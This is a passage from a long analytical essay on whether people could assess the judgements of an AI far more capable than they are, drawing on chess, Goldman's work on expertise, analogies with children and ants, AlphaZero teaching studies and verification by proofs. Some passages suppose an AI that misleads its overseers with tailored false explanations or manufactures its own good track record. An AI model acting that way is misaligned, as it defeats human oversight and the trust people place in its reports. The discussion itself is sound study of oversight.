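Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses a thought experiment to explain how both can happen at once, even though a game is only a series of moves. In every position, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. His prediction for the next move is exactly the same against either opponent, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

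Suppose Yudkowsky gives a queen sacrifice a 2% chance in each of 1,000 positions, and that frequency is right. Kasparov sacrifices his queen in the 20 positions where doing so wins. The computer also sacrifices its queen about 20 times, but in positions picked by chance, where it usually just loses the queen. Yudkowsky's probabilities accurately reflect how often Kasparov makes the sacrifice, but not that he makes it when it wins.

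*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why it is hard to describe exactly what a misaligned AI would do. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands the details of a plan, because a person can expect to lose to Kasparov without being able to name the winning move. But we expect Kasparov to win because we know from the rules of chess what he is trying to do, and because he has won so often. A machine that nobody has built has no such record, and its aims are in dispute. The missing details neither refute nor support a prediction of disaster.

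### Predicting, recognising and confirming

"We can't assess its judgement" may mean that we can't predict what the agent will choose, that we can't recognise a proposed choice as good in advance, or that we can't confirm afterwards that it was good. These failures don't always occur together.

| Choice | Can the observer predict it? | Recognise it as good in advance? | Confirm afterwards that it was good? |
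|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of a 300-digit number | No | Yes, by multiplying them | Yes |
| An air conditioner, for an eleventh-century reader of the plans | No | No | Yes, by switching it on |
| Keeping a suspect in jail to prevent a crime | Often | People disagree | No |

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. They would not have understood the plans for an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. But if somebody had built one and turned it on, they would still have felt the cold air.

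Such a test confirms only the effect that people check. Twentieth-century owners of air conditioners could tell at once that the machines cooled the room, but chemists took decades to discover that some of the coolants damaged the ozone layer.

Some predictions cannot be confirmed at all. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, note that once a suspect is in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend if released. This problem does not depend on superhuman intelligence, since a stupid machine's prediction would be just as hard to confirm.

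### Where an agent can and can't surprise us

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its options in their minds, so it may do something they never thought of. An agent is strongly uncontainable when its best strategies also rely on facts people don't know, and they wouldn't recognise those strategies as solutions even if shown them in advance. For example, the twenty-first century is strongly uncontainable to people in the eleventh.

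People can't predict what an uncontainable agent will do, and if it is strongly uncontainable, they also can't recognise in advance that its strategy would work. But neither definition rules out confirming the result afterwards. The air conditioner example therefore doesn't give enough support to the assessment claim, which says that people couldn't tell whether the agent's judgements are good.

Neither kind of uncontainability can hold in every domain, and noughts and crosses is an obvious exception. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* requires the domain to be "rich", meaning that more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Guessing a random twelve-digit code isn't rich if wrong guesses give no hints, because a genius can't choose the next guess any better than anyone else. Strong uncontainability also requires relevant facts that people don't know. Yampolskiy quotes the argument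 that chemists know enough to be sure that no intellect could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

These limits apply only within the domain. Arbital imagines a machine that can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses, but it turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. People in the tenth century would also have been poor judges of what twentieth-century technology could do. Their position is a weak comparison for ours in chemistry, because modern chemistry has passed far more tests than medieval physics had. The comparison is stronger for human psychology, where people keep discovering unexpected influences on behaviour.

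### What ten straight wins show

Suppose a stranger beats a chess player ten times in a row. One hypothesis is that the two are equally good. Another is that the stranger is 400 Elo points stronger, which gives an expected score of 0.91 per game. If we ignore draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. The probability of ten straight wins is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the first hypothesis and 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39, under the second. The ten wins therefore favour the second hypothesis by about 400 to 1.

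When draws are possible, ten straight wins are stronger evidence that the winner is the better player. If two equal players draw half of their games, each wins only a quarter of them, so a given player has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning ten in a row. A player who wins 85% of games and draws 12% also has an expected score of 0.91, and will win ten in a row about 20% of the time. Ten straight wins are therefore about 200,000 times as likely for the stronger player as for an equal one.

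Somebody who can read a scoreboard but doesn't understand the stranger's moves could do this calculation. So there is no paradox in knowing that an agent is better than us at something we can score, even if we can't follow how it does it.

How confident someone should be after seeing the wins depends on what they believed before. Anyone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be almost certain that the stranger is better. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stranger was better should multiply those odds by 400, which raises the probability to about 29%.

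The wins are also poor evidence of how much better the stranger is. A player with an expected score of 0.99 would win ten in a row about 90% of the time, only 2.3 times as often as one with an expected score of 0.91. The wins are weaker evidence still if we heard of the stranger only because of them. If 1,024 players of equal strength each play ten games against equal opponents without draws, on average one of them will win all ten by luck. A player picked out for such a streak should therefore be tested on ten more games.

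### What the wins don't show

A winning record doesn't guarantee that every decision behind it was good. Fluri and colleagues point out that people can easily judge a chess program by whole games but not by individual moves. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish and Leela both overrate extra pieces that can't produce a win. The essay adds that Stockfish still easily beats humans, so a machine could defeat people without being better at every part of a task.

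A record in one domain is even weaker evidence about another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each works in ordinary patients: 40% of the time for treatment A and 60% for treatment B. Doctors then want its advice on patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both fit everything observed so far. In one, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

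The AI may be relying on either model, so its perfect record doesn't show which treatment it will choose for the new patients, or whether that choice will be right. But Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour in familiar conditions can sometimes rule out certain choices in new ones, especially if the new conditions were already common in the old data.

They also prove that nobody can infer from an AI's behaviour alone whether it regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. Success is also a poor guide to an agent's honesty and aims for the simpler reason that a skilled agent can still be dishonest or mean harm. A fund manager who beats the market for ten years has probably shown skill, but a skilled manager can steal from clients, and may be harder to catch than a clumsy one. The airport passenger relied on the driver's good intentions as well as his driving. If the driver had meant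 to kidnap the passenger, his knowledge of the city would have made things worse.

A record of truthful statements is some evidence of honesty. But people can compile one only from statements they were able to check, and a dishonest adviser has the most to gain from lying about things they can't check.

### Is unpredictability a sign of intelligence?

Unpredictability alone is very weak evidence of intelligence. If a player has 37 legal moves and picks one at random, nobody has more than a one in 37 chance of predicting it. Kasparov is easier to predict, because even a weak player can rule out some terrible moves. An unfamiliar agent can also be surprising without being clever. According to Arbital, an AI may search among options that people rarely consider and still be less competent than they are, and most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

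We can tell a better agent from a random one by what its surprising moves lead to. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, Yudkowsky expects to lose sooner, but when the randomised computer makes one, he expects to win. Yudkowsky's *Lawful Creativity* defines a creative surprise as an option that ranks high in our preferences but low in our search order. An engineer in the age of horses would have dismissed any vehicle with a fire inside it, so he would have been astonished to see a car move. If somebody had poured petrol into a buggy, lit it and blown it up, that would only have confirmed his view.

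A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is unpredictable too, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will finish. As the randomised computer shows, the odds of each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict his win; we also have to know that he is trying to win.

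*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this difference into a calculation. It uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one based on how it responds to each input and the other on a goal it pursues. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains its motion better. For a Go program, "it wants to win" is a far simpler explanation than a list of the numbers inside its neural network.

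*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behaviour by how much better a goal predicts it than chance does. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. The scores are natural logarithms, so 0.69 means that each choice favours the goal over chance by two to one. After ten such choices, the evidence favours the goal by 1,024 to 1.

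A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure therefore detects whether behaviour depends on a goal, not whether the agent achieves anything worthwhile, and even a thermostat could score well. The observer also has to suggest a goal, or at least a set of possible goals, and an agent that pursued something outside that set might look random.

People can sometimes recognise intelligence in a machine's design without knowing what the machine is for. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which we find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders knew how to carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what they wanted it for. But we could infer this only because we know what superconducting cables do. The eleventh-century reader of the air conditioner's plans would learn much less from the alien machine.

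## What do teachers and students, or humans and ants, show about large gaps in ability?

A record of wins is little help in evaluating judgements that people can't score, and nobody has yet lived alongside a machine that surpasses people in virtually every domain. Arguments about the assessment claim therefore often rely on existing gaps in ability, such as those between teachers and students, adults and children, or humans and ants.

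Both critics of AI risk and their opponents can cite the classroom as evidence. Students often judge their teachers correctly, even though the teachers know far more than they do. A class can usually tell after a few weeks whether a mathematics teacher knows the subject or is bluffing. This suggests that a large gap in knowledge doesn't prevent people who know less from judging those who know more.

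The same students may be poor judges of a proof. Suppose the teacher writes a = b on the board and multiplies both sides by a, which gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factorises as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. The mistake is cancelling (a − b), which means dividing by zero because a = b. Every line looks like ones the students have seen in sound proofs, and they know something is wrong only because they already know that 2 isn't 1. If the conclusion had been an unfamiliar statement about prime numbers, they would have had no warning.

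People deciding whether to act on a single judgement by a machine are like the students looking at the proof. If they can't evaluate the judgement, they may still be able to evaluate the machine, as students evaluate a teacher. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone without the relevant knowledge can evaluate even the teacher or the machine.

### Can a layman recognise a doctor?

Plato's dialogue *Charmides* (translated 1927) contains an early argument that they can't. Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates agrees that such knowledge would be extremely useful if it also let us recognise what other people know. Everyone could then leave the tasks they didn't understand to people who did, and a household or state run this way would make no mistakes.

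Socrates argues that knowledge about knowledge doesn't enable a layman to distinguish a doctor from someone who pretends to be one. A layman who had it might be able to tell that a doctor knows something, but not that what the doctor knows is medicine. To find that out, they would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatments are right. Only another doctor could do that, just as other craftsmen can recognise people in their own craft.

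Patients can test doctors without understanding medicine, by noticing who gets better. Socrates' argument assumes they can't, and so implies that nobody could recognise the expertise of an agent that had no equals. Recoveries can mislead patients, because many illnesses clear up on their own, and a quack who treats only colds will have an excellent record. But if one doctor's patients walk again after breaking a leg and another's don't, the town can learn which doctor to visit.

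### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, a version of a problem Plato raised. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that they trust. Goldman sets aside novices who study until they become experts, because people usually have to decide before they could do that.

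He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. How much of this evidence would be left if the expert were a machine with no peers, no independent certifiers, and an interest in the verdict? The machine might, for example, want people to put it in charge of a country's power stations.

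Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't find out whether it is true. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements, so novices can seldom check them directly, but they may still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from skill in debating rather than knowledge. An agent with no peers would make this evidence nearly useless, because it could win the debate whether or not it was right.

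Goldman shows that additional supporters may add no evidence for an expert's view. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true hypotheses of a certain kind and 20% of false ones. Learning that the expert accepts a hypothesis should then multiply our odds that it is true by four. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds are multiplied by four again, or sixteen in all. But if the second person believes whatever the first believes, the factor stays at four, no matter how many such followers there are.

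In general, the second person's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y accepts H, given that X accepts H and H is true) / P(Y accepts H, given that X accepts H and H is false),

where X is the first person, Y is the second and H is the hypothesis. If Y goes along with 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, this factor is 1.5, so the two opinions together multiply the odds by six. Identical copies of a machine would be much like the followers, and a million of them would give us little more evidence than one.

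A medical degree is evidence to patients that established doctors were satisfied with the candidate's methods and knowledge. Patients need to know a little about medicine to use this evidence, since they have to tell a real qualification from a worthless one. Human examiners could certify a superintelligence only up to their own level. If it got full marks in their hardest exam, they would know that it had mastered what they knew, but not whether its views on other matters were sound.

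**Interests.** Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows that only one of two experts has a reason to mislead them should trust the other more. People would still have evidence about the machine's interests if they knew its goals. But this evidence could only give them a reason to trust the machine less, and they would have no disinterested expert of the same ability to consult.

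Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't diagnose a broken air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are very many possible answers. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon, for example, had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that didn't.

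This last source would still be available, because it doesn't require peers or certifiers. But it only covers questions whose answers novices eventually learn, and they may learn them too late. For example, a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 can't help someone who has to choose an astronomer now. Goldman also points out that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train, so a few records can support trust in a whole profession, but nobody could vouch in this way for a machine without equals.

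Such a machine is an extreme case. If several companies built machines of similar ability but with different aims, people could compare the machines' arguments and see where they agreed. But machines trained on much the same data might share many mistakes, and Goldman's calculation shows why their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### What the classroom provides

Students can learn from their teachers and judge them partly because of four conditions that might not hold with a superintelligence.

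Good teachers choose clear examples and check whether the class has followed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that machines doing research do the same, by working out what each human scientist already knows and adapting their explanations to it. By its test, the machines succeed if the scientists can then solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. The computer scientist Donald Michie called a system that passes a test of this kind an ultra-strong learner. A weak learner only improves its own predictions, and a strong one also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read.

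People would learn more slowly from a machine that made no effort to teach them, but they could still study what it did. A machine that tried to mislead them would be much worse, because it could choose its explanations as carefully as a good teacher does. The better it understood its audience, the more convincing its false explanations would be.

A student who can't check a proof this year may be able to check it in three years, so a teacher who bluffs risks being found out later. But if a machine improves at least as fast as the people who study it, they may never be able to go back and find its mistakes. They could learn a great deal from it and still be no better at judging its latest work.

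Teachers and students share a kind of mind, and teachers were once beginners, so they know which steps people find hard. A machine might rely on ideas that have no human counterpart. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives some reason to think this barrier is lower than one might expect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its neural network. Playing the same game seems to have led people and the program to some of the same ideas. But most of this evidence comes from looking for concepts people already had, so it doesn't show how much else the network had learned.

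Few students check whether their physics teacher knows physics, because a university and a school have already done so. If nobody is qualified to examine a superintelligence, we can judge it only by its results. We can see whether a bridge it designed stands up or a patient it treated recovers. But if it recommends keeping a suspect in jail, we can't see whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released.

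People can manage without some of these conditions. Chess players learn from programs that aren't built to be understood, and they can do so safely because the rules of chess determine who won. The assessment claim is much more plausible when all four conditions are missing, especially if the machine is also trying to mislead people.

### The student who surpasses the teacher

In If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat people as the teachers and AI as the student. They answer the objection that a machine trained on human writing can't become better than people. They point out that Deep Blue played chess much better than its programmers at IBM could. AlphaGo learned Go largely from human games, then beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger still.

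They also give a fanciful example about the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never discovered the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler did, using Brahe's data. Suppose someone trained an AI on texts written up to 1601 and had it predict each position of Mars that Brahe would write down. The training would reward whatever helped the AI predict those positions, including an understanding of planetary motion that Brahe lacked.

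The example answers the objection well, so it supports the gap claim. It works because Brahe's notes contain information about Mars as well as about Brahe. An AI that learned to predict pundits' opinions about politics might learn to reproduce their mistakes, unless the training data also recorded what happened afterwards. The example is also only an argument about what is possible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. When they drafted the page in early 2025, they thought language models were "not quite there yet". In a later note they add that AIs have begun to do new mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways, so in parts of mathematics AIs are already overtaking the people they learned from.

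The comparison is less useful for the assessment claim. A supervisor can often check a thesis that contains a theorem the supervisor could not have found. But students write their theses for examiners to read, and they are usually only a little ahead of their supervisors in one narrow subject. We can learn very little from this about assessing a student who is far ahead in everything.

### An eight-year-old who inherits a company

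In 2023, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a comparison involving a larger gap, which AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes. An eight-year-old boy with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company. He needs to hire an adult to run it until he grows up, and many people apply because the prize is so large. He may not be able to tell from interviews, work trials and references who will look after his interests, because a selfish applicant can behave well until hired.

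The boy could learn from good results who is skilled, but not who is honest, as with the fund manager who beats the market. The comparison therefore supports a version of the assessment claim that is mainly about honesty.

The analogy breaks down in several places. The boy had no part in shaping the applicants, whereas people train AI systems, can run the same test on thousands of copies, and can examine the activity inside them. These methods may not be good enough, but the boy has nothing like them. Cotra also stipulates that he has no adult allies, though a real heir would usually have trustees and courts to protect him. They would play the same role as the outside examiners that the classroom relies on.

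The boy also has an advantage that we might lack, because he will grow up. A manager who robs him has to worry about what the boy will find in the accounts ten years later. Nagel's adults who remain at a mental age of nine could never check those accounts.

AI Impacts lists a counterargument to the wider fear that people will lose control to machines that make better decisions. People already own software that is far better than they are at its job, and they haven't generally lost power by using it. This is reassuring about programs that do a single job, such as playing chess or planning routes, but much less so about a manager who runs the whole company.

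### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a far larger gap. He thinks a superintelligence would probably have options that no human could imagine. People can't give an example of such an option, since any example would be something a human had imagined. He therefore puts humans in the superior position and supposes that ants have somehow got them to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. In seven short "memoirs", the humans describe how this turns out under different arrangements:

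1. The humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never study nature. When a disease kills large numbers of ants, they have no idea what to do.
2. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants so that they can kill them.
3. The humans study in their spare time and discover that a fungus is killing the ants, but they keep to their usual tasks.
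4. The humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food is, but can't explain what an infection is.
5. The humans may act on their knowledge only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug.
6. The humans may do anything that leaves the ants' way of life untouched. They spread across the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and don't know that other planets exist.
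7. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some of them on journeys at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. The ants get either a servant that can't use most of its abilities or one whose actions they could never have approved. He mainly discusses how to instruct a superior agent, but two of the cases are also relevant to whether anyone could assess such an agent.

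The antifungal drug is like the air conditioner in the eleventh century. The ants couldn't recognise it as a good idea in advance, but if they could count their dead, they could find out afterwards that it worked. The anteater farms are a harder case, because if the ants judged humans by how many anteaters they killed near the colony, the humans would have an excellent record from a danger they had created themselves. A track record can therefore mislead people when the agent they are judging controls the conditions that produce it. Firefighters occasionally start fires in order to put them out, and investigators catch them because they know what arson is. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they wouldn't know what to look for.

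Conitzer accepts that his analogy is "very much broken" in one way, since humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would build the AI. He thinks this doesn't matter because he is only asking what success would look like. A more serious difference for the assessment claim is that people, unlike ants, can ask questions, keep written records and design experiments. People can suspect that an adviser is harming them in a way they don't yet understand, and start to investigate.

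Anyone who uses the analogy also assumes the size of the gap it illustrates. If Deutsch is right that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to create explanations, no mind could be to us as we are to ants. Conitzer doubts that we are near the limit, partly because humans appeared so recently. He adds that after a century, physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But they can assess the theory extremely well by comparing its predictions with experiments, so the example shows that people can judge something they find hard to grasp.

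Conitzer then asks why talented researchers work on methods that would fail with an AI so far above us. He suggests that many of them have a more modest system in mind, even when they talk about superintelligence. It might be only slightly better than the best people, vastly better at a few things, or a shallow imitator of people that wins through speed and numbers. It might also be able to build a superintelligence without being one, or surpass us intellectually without having access to what it is like to be human. He thinks some of these systems could also threaten human survival, so the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on a gap as large as the one between humans and ants. He also suspects that some researchers haven't fully accepted what superintelligence would mean. This is close to accusing them of tacit denial, but he directs it at people who worry about AI, not at their critics.

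### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Unlike these comparisons, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn from a machine that surpasses them, in this case four of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers represented a chess concept as a vector, or list of numbers, that picks out a pattern of activity in the network. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences from the same search, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

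v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept had to be at least as strong in the sequence that AlphaZero chose. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out irrelevant activity.

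Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore filtered them in three ways:

- They searched only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- They tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. They trained this version on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
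- They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The acknowledgements in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), name the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts, trying about four puzzles on each before the teaching and four different ones after it. During the teaching, they saw the first puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, but nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

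| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could advance and attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king's position. White could then sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster hadn't found the move but called it "clever" after seeing the calculations. The player's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

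AlphaZero's ideas were therefore not strongly uncontainable for these players. The players often failed to find a move themselves, but they could see why it was good when they were shown it with AlphaZero's calculations. This is evidence against the assessment claim in chess, at the present gap in ability between people and programs.

The experiment was very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This error looks too low, because the reported gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts.

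The players may also have improved because they started looking for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, rather than because they learned the particular concepts. The researchers think top players are less prone to this because they search for unusual ideas anyway. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared examples of each concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't run this comparison for the grandmasters, so they couldn't rule the explanation out.

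The scoring rule may have hidden some learning. According to Schut and colleagues' earlier version, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one. Other failures were real. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about using space while a pawn behind, but in a later puzzle on the same concept rejected the right pawn move because of a rook reply, although AlphaZero considered that rook misplaced.

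The largest limitation for the assessment claim is how the researchers selected the concepts. Fewer than 2% passed the filters for teachability and novelty, so we can't use the scores to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and the game was one that the better player wins. Even after the lessons, they would have had little chance of beating AlphaZero.

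### Other people who have learned from machines

People have learned from Go programs that are far stronger than any human player. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That gap implies that the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games against the program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of human games, in which players' agreement with a program like AlphaGo Zero rose steeply after one became publicly available in 2017.

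*Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable before they had access to the program. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved the most. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, which makes it more likely that the program caused the improvement elsewhere. The levelling off suggests that players had learned what they could from the program while still far below its standard.

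Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied 1,155 people with no special expertise. Participants chose ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. A simple learning program found it in under five minutes of training. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered it.

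The researchers arranged people into groups of five generations, each of which could learn from the one before. In 15 of the groups, the first generation included three machines, and the later generations had only people. The best strategy survived in every later generation in nine of these groups and for a while in the other six. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation could describe the strategy in words.

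These people recognised a better player mainly by its score. Participants saw the average results of several players from the previous generation, without knowing which were machines, and 86.7% chose to learn from the highest scorer. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can spread in this way only if people can learn it and can see that it is better. The strategy in their experiment was easy to state in a sentence. They contrast it with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures extremely well but hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

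Language models might make more of this knowledge accessible, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their reasoning about surprising moves in English. But people don't always learn from an explanation. In an experiment reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people practised a strategy for choosing informative tests on electrical circuits, then tried to apply it in two related domains. Some worked alone, while others were given explanations written either by experts or by a system using language models. The model-written explanations were not enough to teach the strategy.

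Explanations may even make people worse at judging advice when they can't check it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which people took advice from AI. When participants received explanations and feedback on how reliable the AI was, they and the AI together tended to do better than either did alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of them did alone. Few of the original experiments were designed to vary feedback, so the pattern doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference, but it fits Goldman's view that novices learn more from a track record than from an argument.

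Knowing something about a subject doesn't always help people recognise a better judge either. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked experienced tutors and people who had never tutored to decide, with advice from an AI, whether tutors had praised students correctly. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently and became more accurate. The experienced tutors often overruled the AI when it was right. Plato's craftsmen could recognise others in their own craft, but these tutors often failed to recognise advice better than their own judgement. If the AI had been less accurate, the tutors' scepticism would have helped them more, and the non-tutors would have made more mistakes by following its advice.

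## Can we check a judgement we could not have reached?

The best argument against the assessment claim is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People who can't learn to think as a machine does may therefore still be able to check its conclusions.

The number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he had five minutes to factor 8051 in a school mathematics contest. He could have divided by each prime number in turn, which works at the 23rd prime, 83, but he ran out of time looking for a quicker way. There is one, because 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who would never have noticed this can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, without having to trust whoever supplied it.

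### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Suppose a delivery company asks whether a van can visit 60 towns and return to the first in under 2,000 kilometres. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good programs solve many such problems without trying every route, but nobody has a method that is fast for all of them. But if a machine produces a route, anyone can add up its 60 distances and check whether the total is under 2,000 kilometres.

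Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP, finding an answer is inherently harder than checking one. Nobody had proved this by late November 2026. At that time, bettors put the chance of somebody settling the question before 2028 above 50%, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, considers an overreaction. The case against the assessment claim doesn't depend on the result, because it relies on checking being easy, not on finding being hard.

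A more serious limitation is that problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for the answer "yes". If the machine replies that no route under 2,000 kilometres exists, it has no route to show, and nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that works for every such claim. Much of what people want to know from an expert has this form, for example that no cheaper design would hold the load or that no attack on the network would succeed.

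### Questioning a prover that may be lying

A person can sometimes check such claims by asking questions. Suppose someone who is completely colour-blind has two balls that feel the same, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls differ in colour, the friend will always know, but if they don't, the friend can only guess, and will get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain of a difference they can't see.

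Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave a general definition of such exchanges in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is an ordinary computer that must finish quickly, but it can toss coins, and it doesn't trust the prover. A type of question has an interactive proof if the verifier has a procedure that meets two conditions:

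- If the statement is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with a probability of at least 2/3.
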